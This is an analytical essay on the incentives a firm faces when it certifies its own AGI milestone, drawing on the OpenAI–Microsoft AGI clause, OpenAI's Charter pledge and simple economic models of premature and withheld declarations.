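# Incentives of a Firm Certifying Its Own AGI Milestone

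## What an AGI declaration is and what can depend on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of what people can do, rather than one narrow task. There is no agreed test for it, but some AI companies have signed contracts or published pledges under which payments stop, licences lapse or duties begin once AGI exists. An AGI declaration is a statement that AGI exists, and the company best placed to make it often has its own money at stake.

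A firm might owe a partner 20% of its revenue until AGI arrives, and also be the one that decides when AGI has arrived. If its revenue is $10 billion a year, it pays the partner $2 billion a year until its own directors vote to declare AGI. OpenAI had a similar arrangement with Microsoft. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at roughly 20%. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes OpenAI's own account of its structure, under which the nonprofit's board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover the AGI system. The technology writer M.G. Siegler called the board's right to decide "a huge conflict of interest". The two companies have since rewritten these terms. Under the April 2026 amendment, described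 in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, the payments run through 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology can do.

A contract of this kind uses the arrival of AGI as a trigger, a condition that starts or ends an obligation once someone finds that it holds. Under self-certification, the party that makes this finding also gains or loses by it. There is a good reason for this arrangement, since a developer can test its models long before any outsider sees them. But the firm with the best information also has the strongest interest in the outcome, and a looser definition gives it more room to decide in its own favor.

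### The words that need judgment

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is fairly concrete for a definition of AGI, because it concerns paid work and leaves aside consciousness, understanding and the nature of intelligence. But anyone applying it to a particular system would first have to define almost every word in it more precisely.

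OpenAI's Charter does not say how to weight different jobs when judging whether a system can do "most" work. Suppose that people who work at computers make up 40% of the workforce and earn 60% of all wages. A system that outperforms all of them at their jobs but cannot do physical work would do most work if jobs are weighted by wages, but less than half if they are weighted by number of workers. A definition can specify the weighting in advance. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes one such proposal, the Economic Turing Test, by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a given job if it does the work and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

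"Economically valuable" leaves open what counts as work, and at which prices. Unpaid care for a child or a parent has no wage. Prices also change. If machines translate for almost nothing, translation becomes a smaller share of the economy, so a system's success can reduce the weight of the work it does well. Doing a task also differs from doing a job. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations, but Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that GDPval grades one-shot tasks, while people hold jobs for months.

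"Outperform" leaves open whom the system has to beat. Fletcher and Khan list the candidates: the best human at each task, a person picked at random, an average over everyone, or in some discussions many people working together. The system could beat them by doing better work, or by doing equally good work faster or more cheaply. The word also distinguishes OpenAI's definition from its competitors' definitions. Google's, which Fletcher and Khan quote, requires a system "at least as capable as humans" at most cognitive tasks, so a system that exactly equalled people at desk work could meet Google's definition but not OpenAI's.

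Even "highly autonomous" is a matter of degree. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the definition into breadth across kinds of work and the ability to do that work without a human directing every action. A system might have the breadth and still need a person to check it every hour, and it is unclear how much checking would disqualify it.

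None of this does harm in a mission statement, but it can in a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, complains that parties whose agreement depends on knowing when AGI has arrived need "something a little more concrete". Two honest people could look at the same system and test results and disagree about whether it meets the Charter definition. A firm with a stake in the outcome therefore rarely has to lie, because it can choose, among several defensible readings, the one that benefits it most.

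### A pledge that depends on a rival's progress

The Charter also contains a pledge, the stop-and-assist clause, under which OpenAI would give up far more than a share of revenue. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It says it fears a race late in the development of AGI, with no time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical triggering condition.

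Under this clause OpenAI has to judge a rival's progress, which it knows much less about than its own. It cannot inspect a competitor's unreleased models, so even a sincere judgment would rest on published results, public products and guesswork. The example is also a forecast, and a single forecast of this kind is almost impossible to falsify. No test could show that a rival's chance was 51% rather than 49%, and a rival that failed to build AGI within two years might still have had a better-than-even chance at the start.

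The remaining conditions give OpenAI several ways out of the pledge. It must find the other project value-aligned and safety-conscious, and a company can nearly always name something its competitor does carelessly. It must also find that the rival is getting there "before we do". The pledge does not apply while OpenAI believes it is ahead, and few companies are quick to conclude that they are losing. The Charter does not assign these findings to anyone outside OpenAI or give rivals a way to demand them. The pledge still has some value because employees and critics can quote it.

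The Charter remains in place alongside OpenAI's newer statement of principles. It was still on the company's website in August 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, neither repeats nor withdraws its stop-and-assist pledge in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He does expect periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before OpenAI proceeds further. That is weaker than the pledge, since two firms can collaborate on safety while competing on everything else. OpenAI named Altman's five principles as the guide to its work in its June 2026 policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026), so it is hard to say how much weight the older pledge carries inside the company.

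### A trigger that needs only accounts

A promise about advanced AI can depend on a firm's profits rather than on anyone's opinion of a machine. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms adopt a windfall clause, a commitment made in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits become extremely large. The proposal is meant for a world in which AI makes a few companies enormously rich while many people lose their jobs.

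The calculation uses the firm's annual profit before income tax, taken from its financial statements, and gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A designated body such as the World Bank would estimate gross world product. The trigger is profit as a share of world product. In the illustrative version, a firm gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

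O'Keefe and colleagues work through the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect a world product of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm would owe nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. No existing firm earns close to that much. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world product, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil firm, was the only company that had reached the 1% bracket. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on a related proposal for a global fund, estimates that even the most profitable company earns several hundred billion dollars too little to reach the 20% bracket.

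This works without anyone having to decide whether a system outperforms humans. A firm can still cheat by holding its profits down with needless capital spending, or by shifting them to an affiliate that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues address the shifting by counting the profits of all affiliates together, and they admit that other tricks probably remain. Auditors and tax authorities, though, handle disputes of this kind every year.

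They also note that if the total a firm owes jumps sharply at some threshold, the firm has a clear motive to manoeuvre as it approaches. Their brackets therefore work like income tax, where the rate on additional profit steps up but the total owed rises smoothly. An AGI declaration causes about as sharp a jump as a contract can contain. The firm with $10 billion in revenue owes $2 billion in the year before the declaration and nothing in the year after, even though its machines may be the same in both years.

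A firm's accounts show its profit, not whether it has built AGI. A laboratory could build AGI and keep it for internal use, or lose its profits to price competition, and owe nothing. Another firm could earn a windfall from systems that no one would call general. This hardly matters for O'Keefe and colleagues' purpose, which is to share out concentrated wealth. It would matter a great deal for the stop-and-assist clause, which is meant to prevent a race before anyone has finished building AGI. If a duty depends on the word "AGI", somebody has to determine that AGI exists or is near, and a balance sheet cannot replace that judgment. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tried a compromise in 2023, when they added a profit test to their agreement.

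Firms also sign such promises and later regret them because a promise that is cheap while the event is remote becomes very expensive once it is close. In a shorter paper also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) estimated that the commitment would cost a firm with a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion by 2060 about $649 million, discounted at 10% a year. That is not vastly more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. Any AGI trigger presents the same problem, because the parties write the definition when little seems to depend on it and interpret it when a great deal does.

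### Declaring too early and failing to declare

A firm that certifies its own AGI milestone can err in two ways. A premature declaration is a finding of AGI before any system meets the agreed definition, and a withheld declaration is a failure to make that finding after a system has met it. A board that misreads its own test results can make either error in good faith. Which error the firm has an incentive to make depends on what the declaration triggers. A firm that must make payments until AGI arrives has an incentive to declare early, while a firm that would take on new duties at AGI has an incentive to declare late or never.

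Fletcher and Khan think that the threshold in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement changed both companies' incentives even when the technology had not changed, and that it may have rewarded delay, vagueness about capabilities and a shifting definition. Their argument is incomplete because it describes only a party that wants to avoid a declaration, while a party that stood to escape payments would have had reason to hurry.

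Premature declarations are also easier to detect than withheld ones. A premature declaration leaves a dated document and usually an injured partner that can afford to sue. Directors can withhold a declaration without a vote by never putting the question on the agenda, which leaves almost no evidence, and outsiders may not know that the relevant system exists. We should therefore expect the record to contain more complaints about early declarations than about withheld ones, whatever the true frequency of each.

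Both terms assume that there is a fact about whether a system meets the definition. Under the Charter definition, that is true only at the extremes. A company that declared a spell-checker to be AGI would be premature on any reading, and one that stayed silent while its systems did nearly all paid work would be withholding. For the wide range of systems in between, the answer depends on how one reads "most" and "outperform", so nobody can prove that a company declared too early or withheld a declaration.

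### Formal findings and public remarks

All this concerns formal findings. A finding is formal if the body designated in a contract or pledge makes it under that document's procedure, and it changes somebody's rights or duties. Most statements that AGI has arrived are not formal findings. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, applied the term AGI to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, but no known contract depends on his opinion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the model's launch in September 2026. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that when someone asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it.

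A remark like this has few consequences for the speaker and may please customers and investors, so it is weak evidence of what the same company would certify with a partner's payments at stake. It still has a little value as evidence, since a partner could quote it in a dispute. Similarly, a company that says nothing in public has withheld a declaration only if an agreement called for a finding and a system had met the definition.

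There are three main ways to check a firm that has a stake in the decision, or to take the decision away from it. An outside panel can confirm or reject the firm's finding, or make the finding itself. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced with Microsoft, for example, independent experts were to verify any declaration. A prespecified test fixes the measurement, the pass mark and the procedure before anyone knows the result, so the firm has fewer interpretations to choose from. A right to contest gives rivals or members of the public standing, which is the legal right to bring a dispute over a finding, or the lack of one, before a court or other tribunal.

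## Theory: when a firm gains by declaring early, late or never

A simple model of the firm's decision has four quantities. Declaring AGI frees the firm from obligations worth B and brings new duties worth D. With probability p, a court or panel overturns the declaration. In that case the firm keeps its old obligations, takes on no new duties, and loses L in damages, legal costs and lost business. If the firm doesn't declare, nothing changes and its payoff is zero.

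On average, a declaration is worth (1−p)(B−D) − pL, and a firm that cares only about money declares if this is positive. Whether AGI exists affects this value only through p, and only if a reviewer is more likely to overturn a false declaration than a true one. This applies even if the directors are honest, since people tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favor.

### Declaring to escape payments

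The figures in these examples are invented and are in billions of dollars. Suppose a firm owes a partner 20% of its revenue, expects revenue of $40 billion a year, and has four years of payments left, so B is 32. If AGI brings no new duties (D=0) and a failed declaration costs the firm 20, a false declaration breaks even when p, the chance that somebody overturns it, is 32/52, or about 0.62. It pays whenever p is lower.

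This is a weak deterrent because few partners could be 62% sure of winning in court under a definition as loose as the one in OpenAI's Charter. If a judge had a 30% chance of overturning any declaration, true or false, declaring would be worth 0.7 × 32 − 0.3 × 20 = 16.4, even long before AGI existed.

By the same arithmetic, a firm can also gain by waiting. Suppose its systems improve steadily, so that a court would overturn a declaration with probability 0.5 this year, 0.3 next year and 0.2 the year after. Each year of waiting costs the firm another 8 in payments. Declaring is worth 6 now, 10.8 in a year and 8.8 in two years, so the firm waits a year, whether its systems already meet the definition or are still five years short of it.

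An outside panel that is right 90% of the time would overturn nine false declarations in ten, so a false declaration would be worth 0.1 × 32 − 0.9 × 20 = −14.8. It would also wrongly overturn one true declaration in ten, so a true one would be worth 0.9 × 32 − 0.1 × 20 = 26.8. The firm would therefore declare if AGI exists and keep quiet if it doesn't, which is what the parties wanted.

With these amounts, a less accurate panel would have the same effect, as long as it overturned more than 62% of false declarations and fewer than 62% of true ones. But the penalty is essential. Without it, a false declaration would be worth 3.2 on average, even with a panel that overturns 90% of them. A firm that could file again after each rejection would have about a 65% chance of getting a false declaration through within ten attempts, assuming the panel's errors were independent.

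### Staying silent to avoid duties

The panel is useless if the firm would rather not declare at all. Suppose declaring AGI also obliges the firm to admit inspectors, slow its releases and share its profits, at a total cost of 40. Declaring now leaves it 8 worse off even if the declaration stands. Allowing for the panel's errors, a true declaration is worth 0.9 × (−8) − 0.1 × 20 = −9.2, so the firm stays silent and the panel has nothing to review. Even a panel that never made mistakes wouldn't help, because the firm would still lose 8 by making a true declaration.

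Suppose outsiders can petition for a finding. When AGI exists, a petition succeeds half the time, and the firm then pays a penalty of 20 for withholding plus the net cost of 8. The expected payoff from silence is now 0.5 × (−28) = −14, which is worse than the −9.2 from declaring, so the firm declares.

| Arrangement | False declaration | True declaration | Silence when AGI exists |
|---|---|---|---|
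| No new duties; a court overturns 30% of declarations | +16.4 | +16.4 | 0 |
| No new duties; a panel is right 90% of the time | −14.8 | +26.8 | 0 |
| Duties of 40; the same panel | −18.8 | −9.2 | 0 |
| Duties of 40; the same panel, and outsiders can petition | −18.8 | −9.2 | −14 |

The right to petition works only if petitions have a reasonable chance of success and the penalty is large enough. If they succeeded less than about 33% of the time, the firm would again lose less by staying silent. Without a penalty, it would lose 4 on average by staying silent and 9.2 by declaring, because silence would at worst lead to the duties it was trying to avoid. Petitions also hurt honest firms. If one unfounded petition in ten succeeded, a firm without AGI would lose 2.8 on average, though it would still have no reason to declare falsely.

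So a panel that only reviews the firm's own declarations can deter premature declarations but not withheld ones. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes such a panel in the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Whether this limit is a defect depends on what the panel's finding triggers. If the finding only ends the firm's payments, a firm that stays silent harms mainly itself. If it also triggers duties to the public, the error that matters most to the public is a withheld declaration, which the panel never reviews.

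### What a bare announcement can convey

The model takes the accuracy of the panel as given, but a panel or partner gets much of its information from the firm. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of how an informed party communicates into two approaches. In one, the informed party can withhold information but can't lie. In the other, which economists call cheap talk, it can say anything without direct penalty.

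*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't. The sender makes a report, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its behavior, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. The receiver, who knows the sender's motives, learns more when their preferences are more alike.

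For example, suppose a system's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to respond at the true level, while the firm always wants a response 0.1 higher. If the receiver believed exact figures, the firm would overstate each one by 0.1, so exact figures aren't credible. But the firm can credibly say whether its system is above or below 0.3. The receiver responds to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A firm at exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so firms below 0.3 prefer to say "below" and firms above it prefer to say "above". If the firm wanted a response 0.25 or more above the true level, even this report would not be credible.

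Under an AGI clause, the parties' interests usually overlap less than this. A firm that would escape payments wants a finding of AGI whatever its systems can do, and a firm that would only take on new duties never wants one. According to *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, messages carry no information in any equilibrium if the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action. So if a firm would declare AGI whether or not it had built it, its declaration is not evidence of AGI.

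In cheap-talk theory, though, the receiver is free to ignore the message. A partner that has signed a self-certification clause can't ignore the firm's declaration, because it has agreed in advance that the declaration will end the payments. The basic problem with self-certification is that it ties large payments to a statement the partner would otherwise have good reason to disregard. If the firm faces a penalty for a false declaration, the declaration is no longer cheap talk, but the penalty works only if somebody can show that the declaration was false.

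### When silence counts as bad news

Outsiders can learn more from the firm's claims if they can check them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, they know the seller has counted them, and the seller can't lie on the label. If there is no label, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". They likewise conclude that a box marked "at least six" contains exactly six. The seller therefore does best to print the true number.

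Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Buyers assume that anything he conceals is unfavorable, so he discloses everything that matters to their decision.

This argument needs conditions that AGI triggers mostly fail to meet. If it held for AGI, withheld declarations would be much less of a problem. The unfavorable news for a firm that faces new duties is that its system meets the definition, so if the firm refused to publish its test results, outsiders would infer that AGI had arrived.

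One condition is that outsiders know the firm has something to disclose. Milgrom points out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, drops this assumption to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, investors can't distinguish a manager who has no information from one who is hiding bad news.

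Suppose half of all sellers haven't counted their apples, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Buyers can no longer assume an unlabelled box is empty. They value it at about 41 apples, and any seller who has counted fewer than 41 leaves off the label. If only one seller in ten hasn't counted, that figure falls to about 24. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds a similar effect in a market for a firm, which withholds less the more likely investors are to know whether it has received information.

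An AI developer can easily appear uninformed. Outsiders may not know that a model exists, or whether anyone has tested it on the relevant work. A firm that expects an unwelcome result can also decline to run the test and then truthfully say that it doesn't know. Any duty to disclose results should therefore come with a duty to test.

Another condition is that the claim be precise enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify because the meaning of "best" is unclear. Defining AGI as a system that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" is closer to the doctor's boast. A firm can release accurate test scores and still dispute whether they meet the definition.

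A firm can mislead by selecting which scores to present, even if every score is accurate. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's data, and there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the most favorable items he has room for. A panel with a few weeks to review a thick file of benchmark results would be in a similar position to the buyer. It could allow for the selection if it knew how many tests the firm had run, so the firm should have to hand over a complete list of tests.

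Grossman also considers qualities that are too costly to verify. A car buyer may not be able to judge how well a car was built but can easily tell when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can substitute for a claim about quality. Buyers become suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. In the model of a declaration, L, the penalty for a rejected claim, can serve as a warranty. If the panel is right 90% of the time and 32 is at stake, a firm with a false claim loses on average when the penalty is above about 3.6, while a firm with a true claim gains on average with any penalty below 288. A firm that offers to pay 50 if the panel rejects its claim therefore gives better evidence of its confidence than a press release would. The offer doesn't show that the claim is true, because a board that had misread its own tests would make the same offer.

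This reasoning concerns what outsiders believe. A buyer who suspects the worst about a seller's apples can pay less for them, but a regulator or partner who is certain that AGI has arrived still can't enforce a duty that begins with a formal finding, unless the contract lets someone other than the firm obtain one.

### Who should call for the audit

There is a respectable economic argument for letting the firm decide when a review happens. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers two parties who want to share a risk, such as the uncertain return on an investment. Only one of them sees the return, and revealing it to the other requires an audit that uses resources. They agree in advance when to audit and how much the informed party will pay in each case.

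Townsend shows that when nobody audits, the payment has to be a fixed amount. If it varied with a return that only the borrower could see, the borrower would always claim the return with the lowest payment. When there is an audit, the payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than the fixed amount, or the borrower wouldn't ask for one. Suppose a borrower has promised to repay 10. If the project earns 6, he calls in an auditor at a cost of 1 and pays the lender 4. If it earns 20, he pays the full 10, because an audit would expose a false claim that it had earned 6. This resembles an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy as the audit. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract requires an audit only when returns are low and the borrower asks to pay less.

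An AGI clause that only ends payments has much the same structure. The firm keeps paying unless it claims relief, and a panel checks the claim. Nobody needs to audit a firm that is paying in full, just as a bank doesn't need to audit a customer who is up to date with the mortgage. This is a good argument for letting the panel wait until the firm comes forward.

The defense fails once AGI brings duties. Townsend's borrower never profits by failing to claim relief he is entitled to, but a firm that faces 40 in new duties profits by not reporting AGI, because its silence is in effect a claim that it owes nothing new. By Townsend's logic, audits should target the claim that saves the informed party money, so here they should target firms that don't report AGI.

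Auditing every silent firm all the time would be expensive, but Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than audits that are certain to happen. The threat of an audit keeps the informed party honest, and the parties save the cost of the audits that don't take place. He notes that governments already time some bank audits partly at random. In the example with duties of 40, suppose the 90% panel sometimes examines a silent firm on its own initiative, and the penalty for withholding is 20. The firm then prefers to declare if the chance of an examination is above about 37%. If the penalty is 100, a chance of about 10% is enough.

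Audits would help when no outsider knows enough to file a petition. But Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, and an audit of AGI might produce only another opinion. Very rare audits with enormous penalties cost little in theory, but they are hard to defend when the panel can be wrong. A court might also refuse to enforce the penalties.

### The value of a right that nobody uses

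The right to declare can be worth a lot to a firm that never declares. Declaring is worth 16.4 to the firm described earlier, which owes 32 and faces a 30% chance that a court would overturn its declaration. Its partner has a 70% chance of losing 32, an average loss of 22.4. If none of the firm's losses from a failed declaration would go to the partner, both sides are better off if the partner buys out the right for any price between 16.4 and 22.4. If they split the difference, the firm gets 19.4 in cash or better terms, and an observer sees only an amicable renegotiation.

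The firm's threat to declare has to be credible. If the 90% panel would hear the case and AGI plainly didn't exist, the firm would lose 14.8 on average by declaring, so the partner could ignore the threat. The panel therefore gives the partner more bargaining power even if it never meets. A partner may want to pay for a panel for that reason alone, even if it expects no declaration for decades.

Reuters suggests that OpenAI and Microsoft reached their 2025 settlement because drawn-out negotiations might have hurt them both. That fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the companies were also negotiating over shares, computing contracts and access to models, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the price was for the AGI clause.

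A firm that holds the right to declare will often prefer a vague definition. For example, a court might overturn 95% of false declarations and 5% of true ones under a precise definition, but half of each under a vague one. The right to declare is then worth 6 under the vague definition, whether or not AGI has arrived. Under the precise definition it is worth 29.4 after AGI arrives and nothing before, since a false declaration would lose money. A firm that sees a 10% chance of AGI during the agreement expects about 2.9 from the precise definition, so it prefers the vague one. It would prefer the precise definition only if it put that chance above about 20%.

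A firm that wants to avoid duties benefits even more from vagueness, because it makes petitions harder to win. In the earlier example, the firm stays silent once a petition's chance of success falls below about 33%. Fletcher and Khan describe AI companies' definitions of AGI as political instruments that affect what outsiders measure and which problems the companies can put off. A company may not have chosen its wording for that purpose, but once money depends on the wording, the company has little reason to clarify it voluntarily.

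Other industries have learned to avoid this. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose buyers are paid to take on the financial risk of disasters such as hurricanes. After disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, the market moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a given location. Buyers of biotech companies similarly agree to pay more if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. These triggers work because they rely on measurements or decisions already made outside the deal. No outside body measures whether systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the parties to an AGI clause would have to create the measurement as well as agree on the threshold.

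### A pledge to help a rival

The incentives are more lopsided under the stop-and-assist clause, because OpenAI would gain nothing financially by finding that a rival is close to AGI. Suppose that finding would require OpenAI to give up the race, at a cost of 100, while finding that the rival isn't close would cost it nothing. Even if outsiders could force the finding half the time, the penalty for withholding it would have to exceed 100 before OpenAI preferred to make it voluntarily, and the Charter sets no penalty.

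OpenAI's typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success, is a forecast that outsiders cannot check, so this incentive could easily influence it. A board that privately put a rival's chance at 55% would be free of the pledge if it lowered its estimate by just five points.

How much a company gives up by keeping the pledge also depends on its position in the race. A company far behind gives up little by stopping, and may even gain by attaching itself to the leader, while a company level with its rival gives up a great deal. OpenAI is therefore least likely to invoke the clause in a close race, even though it wrote the clause to prevent one.

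The best reply is that OpenAI's directors care about more than money. If they think a careless race could be disastrous, the value they place on avoiding it belongs in B. A board that valued the added safety at more than 100 would stop competing. This is possible, and it was the original reason for putting a nonprofit in charge. But then the pledge works only for directors who would probably have stopped without it.

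Outsiders have one limited way to raise the issue. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware regular meetings with the nonprofit's board and senior staff, where an official could ask whether a rival is close to AGI. This makes silence slightly more awkward, but a question at a meeting is much weaker than a petition that ends in a ruling.

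### Reputation, staff and investors

One objection is that a firm wouldn't risk its reputation. Klein and Leffler (1981) developed the standard version of this argument in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. As Rasmusen (1989) summarizes it in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers keep quality high because they expect future prices above the cost of producing another unit and don't want to lose those profits. An AI company with years of large contracts ahead of it has a lot to lose by cheating a partner.

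Reputation belongs in L and can be large enough to matter. In the example with a 30% chance of reversal, a false declaration stops paying if a reversal also costs the firm about 55 in future business. If customers would punish a false declaration even when the court let it stand, a loss of 16.4 would be enough. But reputation deters cheating only if customers can recognize it. They notice when a product gets worse, but under a vague definition they can't easily tell a false declaration from a debatable one. A firm also declares AGI at most once under a given contract, so nobody can learn from its record.

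Concern for reputation does even less to deter a firm from withholding a declaration. Customers don't usually leave a firm for being too modest about its technology, and many wouldn't know that it had anything to declare.

Staff are probably the better safeguard, because they see the test results. An engineer who leaks them makes a false declaration easier to overturn and a petition against a silent firm easier to win. In the example with duties of 40, raising the chance of a successful petition from 30% to 40% is enough to make the firm declare. But staff who own shares gain when the firm escapes a payment or a duty, and those who object may disagree with each other about whether the system meets the definition. Relying on staff would be a mistake unless they have somebody to report to.

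Investors are less reliable because they share in whatever the firm saves, and they may also reward a declaration directly. Reuters, citing The Information, reports that a large contribution from Amazon to OpenAI's $110 billion fundraising could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. In the model, such money adds to B. If a finding of AGI released another 10 from an investor, the firm in the first example would gain from a false declaration whenever the chance of reversal was below about 68%, up from 62%.

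A partner that also owns shares in the firm recovers part of what it loses when the firm stops paying it. Reuters put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 27%, so for every dollar that OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would lose a dollar as a partner and get back very roughly 27 cents through its shares. It would still have good reason to fight, but less than a partner with no stake.

### Hype without a finding

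A different objection is that contracts hardly matter, because AI companies will claim AGI early anyway to impress customers and investors. Siegler takes roughly this view, calling AGI a marketing term and seeing no downside for OpenAI in using it as one.

He is probably right about public remarks. But a company can usually get the publicity from an interview, without a formal finding and the duties or lawsuits that might follow from one. When it can, publicity gives it no reason to declare formally. The desire for publicity should therefore lead to many informal claims and few formal ones. Altman made an informal claim on a podcast in late 2025, according to Reuters, saying that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't much noticed. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft still depended on AGI at the time, and no formal declaration followed.

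Hype can affect the formal decision if some of its benefit depends on an official finding, as it might if an investor's contract required one. The firm would collect that benefit only if its declaration stood. In the example with duties of 40 and the 90% panel, the benefit would therefore have to exceed about 10.2 for a true declaration to be worthwhile, and 188 for a false one. A firm facing such duties also has a reason to be careful in interviews, because a petitioner could quote its boasts as evidence that it was withholding a declaration.

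## Contract documents: who could declare AGI under the OpenAI–Microsoft deal

OpenAI and Microsoft wrote an AGI clause into their first agreement in 2019 and changed it at least three times, in 2023, October 2025 and April 2026. For most of that period, a finding of AGI would have benefited OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. Each change gave Microsoft more protection against a premature declaration.

Outsiders know some versions of the contract much better than others. The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Most public information about the 2023 terms comes from press reports. The two companies published short summaries of their 2025 and 2026 agreements. A court would apply the agreements themselves, which may contain conditions that the summaries leave out.

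| Version | Who decides | Test | What a finding changes | Who can object | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Unclear; OpenAI's board, by its own 2023 account | One highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's role as preferred partner stops short of AGI | Unclear | Contract definition; company statements |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board, with some form of approval by Microsoft | As before, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in total profits | The AGI system falls outside Microsoft's licences and commercial terms | Microsoft, as far as its approval was necessary | OpenAI's account of its structure; press reports of the profit test |
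| October 2025, reaffirmed February 2026 | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Unpublished | Revenue payments end, and so does Microsoft's access to research methods | The panel can refuse; no published right for anyone else | Company summaries |
| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as payments go | None for payments | Nothing for payments, which run through 2030 up to a cap | Nobody needs to | Company summaries; the end of the whole clause is an inference |

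### The 2019 contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that building a product to pay for it would change its focus. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The clause therefore began as a limit on what Microsoft was buying, and somebody would eventually have to decide whether a given system counted as AGI.

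According to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, but in the singular, as "a highly autonomous system". Under the Charter's plural, OpenAI could argue that several specialized systems count together, such as one that beats programmers and another that beats accountants. The contract seems to require a single system that can do most work by itself, which is harder to build. That would have helped Microsoft challenge an early declaration, but only slightly, because OpenAI could have put the programming and accounting models behind the same chat window, and lawyers could have argued at length about whether that made them one system.

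The news item gives the definition but does not identify who was to apply it in 2019 or explain how Microsoft could dispute the result. OpenAI's later account of its structure, quoted by VentureBeat in 2023, leaves the decision about whether AGI has been reached to the nonprofit's board and gives Microsoft no part in it.

Microsoft might have had some influence through a seat on the nonprofit's board, which Fortune (2019) reported it was entitled to but had not yet taken. One vote among six or seven would not have blocked a declaration, and the director would have owed loyalty to the nonprofit. But a director would have seen the test results and known that the board was going to consider declaring AGI, which a partner without a seat might not have.

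In 2019 the clause gave OpenAI little reason to declare AGI early. OpenAI had no large product revenue to share, and Greg Brockman told Fortune that the company could choose whether to license any given technology. If that was right, OpenAI could have kept a valuable model from Microsoft without calling it AGI.

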